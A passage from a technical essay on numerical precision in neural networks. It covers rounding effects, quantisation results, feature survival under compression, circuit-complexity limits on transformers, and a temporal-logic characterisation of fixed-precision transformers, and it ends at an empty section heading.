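The demonstration used a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers scaled its activations down until they fell near the threshold. Standard training calculates derivatives as if the arithmetic were exact, so it could not exploit the effect. The researchers instead used evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and favours those that improve the results. The network reached 96.7% test accuracy, compared with 92% after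 standard training.

An analysis using real numbers would wrongly predict that this network's three layers are equivalent to one. This is the best evidence that rounding can perform part of a network's computation. But the network relied on whether values were large enough to avoid becoming 0, not on the billions of separate FP32 values. Producing it also took deliberate scaling and an unusual training method. The same weights would presumably lose most of the benefit on hardware and software that keep smaller numbers instead of setting them to 0.

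### Training and running models in fewer bits

Quantisation, which stores weights or activations in fewer bits, tests whether a typical network depends on the details of its rounding. If it does, the change of number format should ruin the network.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on 10 trillion tokens, one mostly in 4 bits and the other in 8. On the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at maths (86.88% against 86.20%) and worse at coding (56.67% against 59.52%).

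Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, improved on NVIDIA's 4-bit training method and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final training loss was within 1.2% of BF16 training for an 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These gaps are larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was less than 0.1%. Both models kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. Training of the smaller model broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits.

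Two separately trained networks may reach similar scores by different means, so converting a finished network to lower precision is a more direct test. The results vary widely. Nemotron 3.5 Super lost little accuracy in 4 bits. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) converted only the weights of several smaller models, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.5% to 36.5% in a 4-bit format called NF4. Conversion can also change specific behaviors without much effect on general quality. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) cites a study by Kadadekar in which 4-bit models refused requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often while the quality of their output held up.

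Ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, are a more extreme case, but the available evidence comes from small models. *TernaryLM* (2026) describes a 132-million-parameter transformer trained with ternary weights from the start, which reached a validation perplexity of 58.42 (lower perplexity means better text prediction). Its validation perplexity was 1.05 times its training perplexity, compared with 3.51 times for an otherwise identical FP32 model. The FP32 model's higher ratio suggests heavy memorisation, so the comparison reflects overfitting as much as number format. In models with about 60,000 parameters, *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that transformers recovered from the switch to ternary weights with more training and recurrent networks did not, though the paper lists other possible explanations. As with 4-bit weights, the activations can still take many more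 values than the weights.

### What happens to interpretable features

Models with similar test scores can still differ internally. Researchers have checked several of the structures they use to interpret models, including steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction in the residual stream, usually the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts. Adding it during generation changes the model's behaviour, for instance making its text more positive.

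Bhandari and Wade computed steering vectors separately for the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Similarity to the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 for the 4-bit ones. The directions therefore stayed roughly the same even in Mistral, which lost a third of its maths accuracy.

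Varshney cautions that such numbers mean little without a measure of chance variation, since different prompts give slightly different directions even in an unchanged model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction associated with refusing harmful requests had a similarity of 0.9999 to the original after 8-bit quantisation and 0.9647 after 4-bit quantisation, a rotation of about 15 degrees. Directions computed from two halves of the same prompts, both run through the 4-bit model, had an average similarity of 0.980. The 4-bit rotation was therefore larger than chance variation would explain, and the experiment detected no rotation at 8 bits.

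*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) is the most detailed study, and it concerns features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can label many of these features. Duan applied one autoencoder to a model before and after quantisation, on the same text, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

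| Bits per weight | Change in Gemma-2-2B's perplexity | Gemma-2-2B features surviving | Pythia-70M features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of its features failed the test. Most of the losses at moderate precision were partial. At 6 bits, every Gemma feature that failed still had a correlation of at least 0.5 with its original activity. The survival rates depend heavily on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, the rate is 80% with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with a threshold of 0.95. The 4-bit row probably overstates the losses in commercial models, because Duan used a simple rounding method with one scale for a whole row of weights, whereas NVFP4 uses a separate scale for every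 16 numbers.

Blurring a network's features may still affect what it can do. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantised small models kept writing rare words they could no longer define. The paper suggests that defining a word requires several features to work together, so slightly blurring each one could spoil the definition, but it did not test this inside the models.

### Rounding cells as units of meaning

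A rounding cell is the set of real numbers that a format rounds to the same value. In E2M1, for example, everything between 2.5 and 3.5 rounds to 3. If these cells were a network's units of meaning, moving an activation into a neighbouring cell would change what it represented.

Networks tolerate changes much larger than the gap between neighbouring BF16 values. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that storing the weights in NF4 moved average activations by 7% to 11%, and steering the models away from toxic text still worked. Neighbouring BF16 values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%, so a 7% change moves a number past about 9 to 18 of them. A distinction that survives this must span many BF16 values or depend on the combined direction of many activations.

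The cells of a 4-bit format are far wider, and a network trained with them could in principle learn to use their edges, as OpenAI's network used the threshold near zero. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model probably did not, because it was trained mostly in 4 bits but still performed about as well as the 8-bit model when tested in BF16, where those edges do not exist. The last layers also needed higher precision, which suggests that they use differences too fine for 4-bit cells to record. This counts against treating those cells as units of meaning.

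Quantisation damages features, but Duan found nearly the same damage after pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. When pruning raised perplexity by about as much as 6-bit rounding, the rankings of features by damage were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. The damage from quantisation therefore doesn't show that features depended on the original cells. A feature's strength mattered more than the method. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activity, 5% survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Noise affects continuous signals in the same way, because weak signals disappear first whatever the source of the noise.

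None of this rules out a network that relies on a few particular rounding boundaries. To identify such a network, a researcher would have to show that moving a boundary changes its behaviour in a specific way that random noise of the same size does not. Moving a boundary in OpenAI's network would probably have such an effect.

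## Circuit-complexity limits on bounded-precision transformers

Rounding changes what a particular network computes, and a limit on the number of bits restricts what any network of a given design can compute, whatever its weights. Complexity theorists study such restrictions by asking which problems a design can solve for inputs of every length. For transformers that answer in a single pass, they usually compare the network with a Boolean circuit. A proof that logic gates can do everything a transformer does establishes something different from the finite-state argument, though the two may sound alike.

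### Circuit families

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that compute with bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds roughly to running time if each gate computes as soon as its inputs are ready. Interpretability researchers use "circuit" differently, to mean a group of neural network components that perform a task together.

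A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a circuit family, with one circuit C_n for each length n. The family's size and depth are functions of n.

A circuit family can solve problems that no algorithm can solve if its circuits don't have to be constructed by a single procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, give an example based on the halting problem. Suppose the right answer for a string of n ones is "yes" exactly when the nth Turing machine eventually halts. No algorithm can compute the answer for every n, but a circuit family can solve the problem because C_n, the circuit for inputs of length n, only has to output one fixed bit. Uniform families rule this out by requiring a single procedure that constructs C_n from n, typically a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to log n.

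### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Three classes of problems matter for transformers. All of them limit the size of C_n to a polynomial in n, such as n^3.

- AC0 contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a constant depth, where a gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Equivalently, it allows threshold gates, which test whether at least (or at most) k inputs are 1.
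- NC1 contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log n.

A single majority gate can decide whether most of the input bits are 1, but no AC0 family can. AC0 families also can't compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), which a threshold circuit can do but needs two layers for. For four bits, the first layer tests whether the number of 1s is at least 1, at most 1, at least 3 and at most 3. The second layer is one gate that outputs 1 if at least three of these tests succeed. The input 1011 has three 1s and passes every test except "at most 1", so the output is 1. The input 1010 has two 1s and passes only "at least 1" and "at most 3", so the output is 0. The same design works for n bits with n + 1 gates.

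Without threshold gates, the obvious two-layer circuit for parity needs a separate AND gate for every input with an odd number of 1s. For 20 bits, that is 524,288 gates. More layers reduce the number, but Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no fixed number of layers makes it polynomial in the number of bits.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, gives a standard example, deciding whether a formula such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) is true. This problem is NC1-complete, so if TC0 contained it, TC0 would contain all of NC1. Checking only that the brackets match is easier, and transformers can do that.

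AC0 is contained in TC0, which is contained in NC1. AC0 is smaller than TC0 because TC0 circuits can compute parity and AC0 circuits cannot. Researchers often assume that TC0 is also smaller than NC1, but the question appears to be still open in December 2026, even though AI systems settled many problems in complexity theory that autumn. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) lists the Unique Games Conjecture and a full derandomisation of logarithmic-space computation among the results that OpenAI released in October. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of circuits that add and multiply numbers. Fortnow's posts over the next ten days, up to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), mention no separation of TC0 from NC1. According to the post on VP ≠ VNP, the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

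Known lower bounds for threshold circuits look close to what would separate TC0 from NC1. A threshold circuit of depth d needs roughly n^(1 + 1/2.41^d) wires to compute parity. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that TC0 and NC1 must differ if an NC1-complete problem needs roughly n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires for every constant c > 1.

### Why log-precision transformers are in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a uniform TC0 circuit family can compute whatever a transformer with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers computes. Each vector in such a transformer has at most c log n bits for an input of n tokens, where c is a constant. A vector can therefore store its own position in the text or pointers to a few other positions, but not the whole text, which needs a number of bits proportional to n.

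The proof starts with a lookup table. A function of c log n bits has 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs. This number is polynomial in n, so a polynomial-size circuit can have one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only for that bit pattern. Each output bit then needs one OR gate, connected to the AND gates for the patterns where that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3. For n = 1,024 and c = 2, the function has 20 input bits and the table has 1,048,576 AND gates. A table for a function of 1,024 input bits would need 2^1,024 AND gates.

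Lookup tables cover every step that involves only one or two vectors, but attention also adds up contributions from all n positions. The exponents of these floating-point numbers can differ widely, so Merrill and Sabharwal turn each number into an integer by shifting its digits according to its exponent. Each exponent has a number of bits proportional to log n, so its value is at most polynomial in n and the integers have polynomially many digits. By an older theorem, exact addition of n such integers is in TC0. The circuit rounds only once, when it cuts the total back to c log n bits, so the result doesn't depend on the order of addition, unlike on real chips.

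The proof needs TC0 rather than AC0 because of this sum. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can add two numbers, but adding n numbers includes counting n separate bits as a special case. A circuit that could count n bits could also compute majority and parity, neither of which is in AC0.

Now let D be the depth of the circuit for one such sum. To imitate one layer, the circuit

- looks up an attention score for every pair of positions (depth 3),
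- adds the scores for each position, to get the total by which it will divide them (depth D),
- looks up each vector multiplied by its share of that total (depth 3),
- adds these weighted vectors (depth D),
- looks up the layer's final function of the result (depth 3).

Each layer therefore takes a depth of 9 + 2D. Looking up the vectors for the input tokens takes another 3, so a transformer with L layers needs a depth of

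3 + (9 + 2D) × L.

For 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200D. Input length doesn't appear in the formula because the circuit handles all positions in parallel, so a longer text makes it wider but not deeper. To show that the family is uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a Turing machine that prints the whole circuit while storing little more than the current layer, the current position and n.

The theorem implies that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer can correctly evaluate logical formulas of every length in a single pass. If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that these limits apply only when the input length n is large enough, and the proof doesn't say how large.

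These limits also stop applying when a model can write intermediate steps and read them back, as current reasoning models do. With polynomially many steps, uniform transformers can solve every problem in P, according to earlier work summarised in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025).

### More precision, same class

Chiang's extension shows that these transformers stay in TC0 even when each number has polynomially many bits, so their confinement to TC0 does not depend on low precision. Under this allowance, a text of 1,000 tokens could have numbers of a million bits.

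Lookup tables no longer work at this precision, because a table for a million-bit number would have 2^1,000,000 entries. Chiang instead uses older proofs that TC0 circuits can multiply and divide long numbers, and approximates the exponential function in attention by the first terms of its Taylor series. Addition also needs a new method, since exponents with polynomially many bits can be exponentially large, and shifting the digits to align the numbers would produce integers too long for the circuit. The circuit groups numbers with similar exponents into blocks and adds up each block exactly. The gaps between blocks are so wide that the rounded answer depends only on the largest total, unless that total is exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the second-largest total determines which way to round.

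Chiang also proves a version without rounding, for transformers with fractions as weights and no layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector). In these networks, each position attends equally to the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. If the position vectors are short, the exact fractions need a number of bits that grows at most like n^L for L layers, which is still polynomial in n.

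A transformer is therefore limited to TC0 mainly because it runs a fixed number of parallel steps, and being in TC0 is poor evidence that a network is discrete. TC0 includes transformers whose numbers are exact fractions, and the number of possible values grows with the length of the text.

### Constant precision and AC0

A deployed model uses a fixed number of bits per value. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. According to London and Kanade's summary of the result, constant-precision transformers can solve only problems in AC0, and not all of those.

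The difference comes from the sum over n positions. London and Kanade use a format with p bits before the binary point and p bits after it. They add numbers from left to right, round after every addition, and clamp any total that leaves the format's range. At constant precision, a running count soon stops increasing, as it does in any fixed format. In E2M1, for example, repeatedly adding 1 never takes the total past 4. The total can show that the count is at least four, but not whether a large count is odd or exceeds half of n.

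The same reasoning works for any mixture of numbers. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so if one total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same number is added to both. If adding a sequence of numbers raises the total, adding the same sequence again can raise it further or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Repeating a sequence therefore can't make the total alternate between two values, which tracking parity would require. AC0 contains every finite-state machine that lacks such cycles.

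A different overflow rule would change the result. Adding bits in a one-bit number that wraps around, so that 1 + 1 = 0, computes their parity. London and Kanade note that wrap-around arithmetic would move their constant-precision transformers from AC0 to ACC0, a larger class that includes gates for counting modulo a fixed number.

### What "constant precision" assumes

The transformers in these theorems differ from real models in a few ways. London and Kanade fix the number of layers and attention heads but let the width (the number of values in each vector) grow in proportion to log n. If precision and width were both constant, a vector would have a fixed number of possible patterns, too few to give every position in a long text its own label. The vectors that encode position may depend on n as well as on the position. In the non-uniform version, which Li and colleagues also use, the weights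 may be completely different for every length. In the uniform version, a Turing machine with logarithmic memory must be able to compute the weights and the position vectors.

"Constant precision" thus means that each number has a fixed number of bits, while the network's width grows with n. London and Kanade defend this growth by pointing to practice. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta doubled the width of its largest model and extended the context window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens, though each model still has a fixed width.

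The growing width also means that a constant-precision vector has a number of bits proportional to log n, just as a log-precision vector of fixed width does. The network can't use the bits in the same way, though, because a single number containing them all can count up to n, while each of many short numbers gets stuck at a small total.

Rounding rules also affect attention. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, consider an attention head that gives each of n tokens an equal weight of 1/n. Once 1/n is less than half of the smallest positive number in the format, every weight rounds to 0 and the head receives nothing. By their formula, this happens beyond about 2,048 tokens in an 8-bit format, 67 million in FP16 and 2^134 in BF16. Every fixed format has such a limit, but the one for BF16 is far longer than any text.

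London and Kanade's transformers avoid this limit through clamping. The attention weights share a denominator, which is a sum over all positions. Once that sum is clamped at the format's largest value, the weights stop shrinking, and a head can attend to any number of tokens at once. Two theorems about "constant-precision transformers" may therefore describe models with different abilities. Chiang suggests avoiding this problem by limiting the error in the network's final output rather than specifying how each step rounds.

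London and Kanade also consider quantisation. If both weights and activations have constant precision, the transformer is limited to AC0. If the weights have constant precision but the activations have logarithmic precision, it can still compute every function in TC0, given enough pause tokens and feedforward layers that can apply exact thresholds. Models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations are closer to the second case, though strictly their activations also have constant precision.

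### Pause tokens

An upper bound such as TC0 leaves open whether transformers can solve every problem in the class. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal gave a partial answer with a transformer that can evaluate any TC0 circuit described in its input, using two transformer layers for each circuit layer. However, the circuit description must be supplied to the transformer.

London and Kanade removed this requirement by adding pause tokens, meaningless symbols such as "..." that follow the real input. Each pause token stands for one gate or one wire of a circuit, and the position vectors record what each wire connects. The first layer in each pair of transformer layers copies the outputs of earlier gates to the wire tokens. In the second layer, each gate token attends to its wire tokens and adds up their values, and the feedforward part turns the sum into a 0 or 1.

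Precision determines which gates this method can imitate. For an OR gate with a thousand inputs, the network only needs to distinguish a sum of zero from a nonzero one, which it can do even when the total stops growing. For a majority gate, it must distinguish 500 from 501, which takes more precision. With polynomially many pause tokens, constant-precision transformers can therefore solve exactly the problems in AC0, and log-precision ones exactly those in TC0.

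At constant precision, non-uniform transformers need pause tokens to solve every problem in AC0. London and Kanade show that a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can replace a transformer without pause tokens, which has only n positions. But for any fixed polynomial, AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. For uniform transformers, London and Kanade proved that pause tokens add power only at a fixed depth, and only when the number of pause tokens grows faster than any polynomial. At logarithmic precision they could not prove this, because a circuit that imitates attention needs about n^2 wires and the known lower bounds for TC0 are smaller.

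They also trained a two-layer transformer on parity, with inputs of 20 to 300 bits. Trained only on the final answer, the network did no better than guessing at any length, with or without pause tokens. It improved with hints, which were extra training targets for intermediate results such as "at least j of the bits are 1". Even with hints, the standard version, in which each position can use only what came before it, was guessing by 100 bits without pause tokens. Allowing every position to use the whole input kept accuracy nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and pause tokens did better still. Parity is in TC0, so the theorems permit a solution, but they don't show whether training will find it. The experiment used ordinary precision because heavily quantised models were unstable in training.

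### "In TC0" and "finite-state"

Membership of a circuit class and finite-stateness are different properties, and neither implies the other. Five small problems and the formula example illustrate this:

| Problem | Finite-state machine? | In AC0? | In TC0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "ab"? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Yes, two states | No | Yes |
| Is the text some a's followed by equally many b's? | No | Yes | Yes |
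| Are most of the bits 1? | No | No | Yes |
| Are five cups back in their original order after a series of swaps? | Yes, 120 states | No | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| Is this logical formula true? | No | No | Only if TC0 = NC1 |

The a's and b's problem is in AC0 because the circuit C_n only handles texts of length n. If n is even, it checks that the first half is all a's and the second half all b's, which takes one AND gate and some NOT gates. A finite-state machine has to handle every length with the same states, so it would have to count the a's. For the cups problem, a finite-state machine needs only one state for each possible order, but it has to process the swaps one after another, and nobody knows how to do this in a constant number of parallel steps. Chiang cites a 1992 theorem by Barrington and colleagues that every finite-state problem is either in ACC0, and so in TC0, or NC1-complete,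 and the cups problem is NC1-complete.

Logarithmic precision doesn't make a transformer finite-state either, because the set of possible values for each number grows without limit as the text gets longer. With 2 log n bits for a text of n tokens, each number has about a million possible values at 1,000 tokens and about a trillion at a million tokens.

At constant precision, each number in a transformer can take only a fixed set of values, but the transformer stores more numbers as its text grows. Counting bits is therefore not enough to prove that, under suitable assumptions, fixed-precision transformers recognise only regular languages. The proof describes the transformers in temporal logic instead.

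A deployed model with a maximum context length computes a function in AC0 and is also a finite-state machine, but neither description is informative. Any function on inputs of bounded length is in AC0, because a lookup table for each allowed length has a fixed size, however large. The model is a finite-state machine by the bounded-window argument, whether or not it has been trained.

### What the circuits and formulas describe

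Merrill and Sabharwal suggest threshold circuits as a good language for describing the mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers. The circuit in their own proof has one AND gate for each bit pattern, and the proof works for any attention scores and any layer function that the network could compute within the precision limit. Training affects only which patterns connect to which OR gates. A network with random weights has a circuit with the same layout, so the circuit is not a mechanism of the kind that researchers extract.

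At realistic sizes, the table is also far too large to build. For a text of about a million tokens, log n is about 20. A vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has 131,072 bits, so c is about 6,554 and the lookup table has about n^6,554 gates. This is still polynomial in n, so it satisfies the definition of TC0. A circuit with a separate adder or multiplier for each operation would be much smaller, but its gates would represent the arithmetic rather than the distinctions the network had learned.

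The authors' paper on logic gives a more readable equivalent. Its sentences belong to first-order logic with majority, in which variables such as i and j stand for positions in the text. A sentence may require something of every position, of at least one position, or of at least half of them. Writing M for "at least half", the sentence for equally many a's and b's in the right order is

Mi. a(i) ∧ Mj. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,l. (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k).

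The sentence requires that at least half the letters are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every log-precision transformer that classifies texts has an equivalent sentence in this logic, provided its weights are the same for every input length. The converse is unproven, and they expect that transformers cannot express many sentences in the logic.

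They speculate that translating models into this logic could help interpretability, since each part of a logical sentence states a condition on the input, while the parts of a transformer map one set of arbitrary internal vectors to another. A short sentence for a real model would be useful, but the theorem guarantees only that some sentence exists, and an exact description of a model can explain very little. For example, the theorem also implies that the transformer's yes-or-no answer for any text equals one particular bit of the result of dividing one whole number by another, where both numbers depend on the transformer and the text. This division reproduces the answer exactly without explaining why the model accepted one text and rejected another.

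Even a readable logical sentence would describe the network's behaviour, not its internal states, because the sentence's variables refer to positions in the text. The same sentence would describe two transformers that give the same answers by different internal methods.

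## Temporal logic for fixed-precision transformers

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved that the fixed-precision transformers they study can recognise exactly the sets of texts definable in one small temporal logic, a logic for describing which events came before which. They did this by translating the transformers into formulas and formulas back into transformers. The translation into logic also shows that these transformers recognise only regular languages. No other formal result is better evidence that a transformer is already symbolic, because every such network has an equivalent formula built from letters and logical connectives.

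The theorem covers transformers with four properties:

- Every number, including each intermediate result, belongs to a fixed finite set. The width of the network is fixed too.
- Attention uses softmax. For each position, an attention head computes a score for every position it can use, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total to get weights that add up to 1.
- Each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, a rule known as strict future masking.
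- The model has no position encodings, the extra numbers that mark where in the text each token stands.

A network "recognises" a language, which is a set of texts, if it correctly outputs whether any text, of any length, is in the set after a single pass. It outputs this yes or no at an end marker placed after the last letter.

### The logic LTL[P]

A formula in LTL[P] is true or false at each position of a text. The simplest formulas are single letters, so a is true wherever the text has an a. Formulas can be combined with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The only temporal operator is P, for "past". Pψ is true at a position if ψ is true at some earlier position. A text satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the end marker. For texts made of a's and b's:

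- P a means that the text contains an a.
- P(b ∧ P a) means that it contains a b with an a somewhere before it.
- P(a ∧ P a) means that it contains at least two a's. Further nesting gives any fixed number.
- P(b ∧ ¬P(a ∨ b)) means that it begins with b, since only the first letter has no letter before it.

P does not indicate how far back something happened, so no formula in LTL[P] can define the texts that end with b. If the alphabet has a third letter, no formula can define the texts in which an a is immediately followed by a b either.

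### Automata that never go back

LTL[P] is equivalent to partially ordered automata, finite-state machines that never return to a state after leaving it, though they may stay in a state for any number of letters. The automaton for P(b ∧ P a) can only move forward through three states: no a yet, an a but no later b, and an a with a later b.

Li and Cotterell showed that LTL[P] defines exactly the languages of these automata. LTL[P] can describe each automaton because an automaton that cannot return to a state it has left is in a given state if it has entered that state and not yet left it, and P can express both conditions. Conversely, they proved that a formula with at most K nested P's cannot detect an extra half-repetition of a pattern that has already repeated K times. For example, a formula with two nested P's cannot distinguish abab from ababa. An automaton that cycled between two states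 could distinguish such texts after any number of repetitions.

The thermostat with the states off, waiting and on is not partially ordered, because a warm reading always takes it back to off. No equivalent automaton is partially ordered either. So no transformer covered by the theorem can determine, for every sequence of readings, whether the heating is on, even though three states are enough to run the heating.

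Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, attribute the restriction to how a transformer stores earlier tokens. The vectors for those tokens stay in memory, and later tokens can add new vectors but never remove or overwrite the old ones. A recurrent network, by contrast, overwrites its hidden state at every step. Because a partially ordered automaton can change state only a limited number of times, Henry and colleagues could also prove that two of these transformers must agree on all texts if they agree on every text up to a certain length, though at ordinary precision that length is far too large to test.

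### From transformer to formula

To translate a transformer, Li and Cotterell write a separate formula for each possible value of each coordinate of each vector. Each formula is true at exactly the positions where that coordinate has that value.

In the first layer, if the vectors for the letters a, b and c have first coordinates 0.5, 1 and 0.5, then "the first coordinate is 0.5" becomes a ∨ c. Any step that works on one position at a time becomes a lookup table, as in the circuit proof, with "or" joining the input combinations that produce each output.

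Attention is harder because it adds up terms from all earlier positions, and the number of positions has no limit. It involves two sums. The first is the total that softmax divides by, which contains no negative terms. Li and Cotterell illustrate it with a format that has only the non-negative values 0, 1 and ∞, where 1 + 1 overflows to ∞. The total is

0 if no earlier term is 1 or ∞,

1 if exactly one earlier term is 1 and none is ∞,

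∞ in every other case.

A formula therefore only needs to distinguish between none, one and more than one, and P(ψ ∧ Pψ) expresses "more than one". The same method works for larger formats, with higher thresholds.

The second sum adds up the weighted vectors, whose coordinates can be negative, so the total can fall as well as rise. Here the proof relies on a limit on how many weights can be non-zero. If the weights add up to 1 and the smallest positive number in the format is m, at most 1/m of them can be non-zero. Li and Cotterell call this limit the maximum attention span. For any format whose largest number is at least 1, it is

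N_max = ⌊1/m⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. E2M1, whose smallest positive number is 0.5, has a span of 2. Rounding to the nearest value can stretch this a little, since three weights of 1/3 would each round up to 0.5, but it can at most double the limit. With a bounded number of terms, a formula can again list every combination.

An attention score depends on two positions, the one attending and the one it attends to. Li and Cotterell therefore do the translation in a logic that has two position variables and can only look backwards, and they prove that this logic is equivalent to LTL[P].

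### From formula to transformer

In the other direction, Li and Cotterell build a transformer with one coordinate for each part of the formula, which is 1 at positions where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. The transformer computes "not" as 1 − x, and "and" as x + y − 1 with negative results replaced by zero.

For Pψ, an attention head gives equal weight to all earlier positions where ψ is true and none to the others. The head outputs a positive signal if there are between 1 and N_max such positions. If there are more, every weight rounds to 0, and the head wrongly outputs 0. Earlier proofs avoided this by allowing more precision. Li and Cotterell instead add a second attention layer.

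Their example uses a text of five positions and an attention span of only 1:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head's attempt at Pψ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ ∧ first attempt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head, applied to the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First attempt ∨ second head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head is wrong at positions 4 and 5, where ψ has been true twice. The third row marks the positions where ψ is true and the first head still works. There are at most N_max of these, because the first head fails from then on. The second head can therefore attend to all of them without its weights vanishing. It detects whether ψ has been true at least twice, and the first head handles the case where it has been true once. The last row is correct at all five positions.

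The same construction works for a language model that predicts the next token. Given a partially ordered automaton, Li and Cotterell build a network with one coordinate for each state. The current state's coordinate is 1 and the others are 0, so the automaton's state can be read directly from the network. The theorem doesn't imply that training produces a network organised this way.

### Testing on longer strings

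Li and Cotterell tested whether trained transformers follow the theory. For each of twelve languages, they trained a five-layer transformer with 64 coordinates per position on strings of up to 40 letters, then tested it on strings of 41 to 500 letters. They did this 15 times per language, using five random seeds and three learning rates, with a million training steps each time. A language counted as recognised only if at least one run classified every test string correctly. In many tasks, the strings outside the language differed from strings in it by a single letter.

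| Language | In LTL[P]? | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with b | Yes | 100% | 99.4% |
| Contains an a | Yes | 100% | 88.8% |
| Contains an a and, somewhere later, a b | Yes | 100% | 98.3% |
| Ends with b | No | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Contains an a immediately followed by a b | No | 62.1% | 57.9% |
| "ab" repeated any number of times | No | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| Balanced brackets, at most two deep | No | 83.4% | 64.2% |
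| Even number of b's | No | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| Some a's followed by equally many b's | No | 83.3% | 53.6% |

The transformer recognised all five languages in LTL[P] and none of the seven outside it. An LSTM trained for comparison reached 100% on all twelve in at least one run, so the training data was good enough to learn from. A person would find it equally easy to check the first letter or the last, but the transformer solved one of these tasks almost every time and did little better than guessing on the other.

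These results support LTL[P] as a guide to what transformers learn well enough to apply to longer strings, but they are weak evidence that limited precision is the reason. The networks used FP32, whose attention span is about 7 × 10^44 positions, and no test string had more than 500. Li and Cotterell point out that attention could cover every earlier position in these strings without any attention weight rounding to zero. Such rounding therefore cannot explain the failures. A network with suitable parameters could have compared the numbers of a's and b's, but training did not produce one that worked at every tested length.

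According to Henry and colleagues, a richer formalism called C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting, is also highly predictive of which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. C-RASP can express whether most of the letters are a's, which LTL[P] cannot. The twelve tasks did not include this one, and testing it would help to show which of the two theories fits trained networks better.

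For three languages, Li and Cotterell also trained a linear classifier to identify the automaton's current state from the activations of a transformer trained to predict the next letter. For the two languages in LTL[P], the classifier could separate the states, and the transformer's predictions were perfect in its best run. For the third, the best run predicted 98.3% of letters acceptably, but the states overlapped, and even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them perfectly. These results are better evidence of symbolic structure than the theorem, because they concern distinctions that a network learned in training. However, the researchers already knew which automaton to look for, and the automata had only two or three states.

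### Adding local attention

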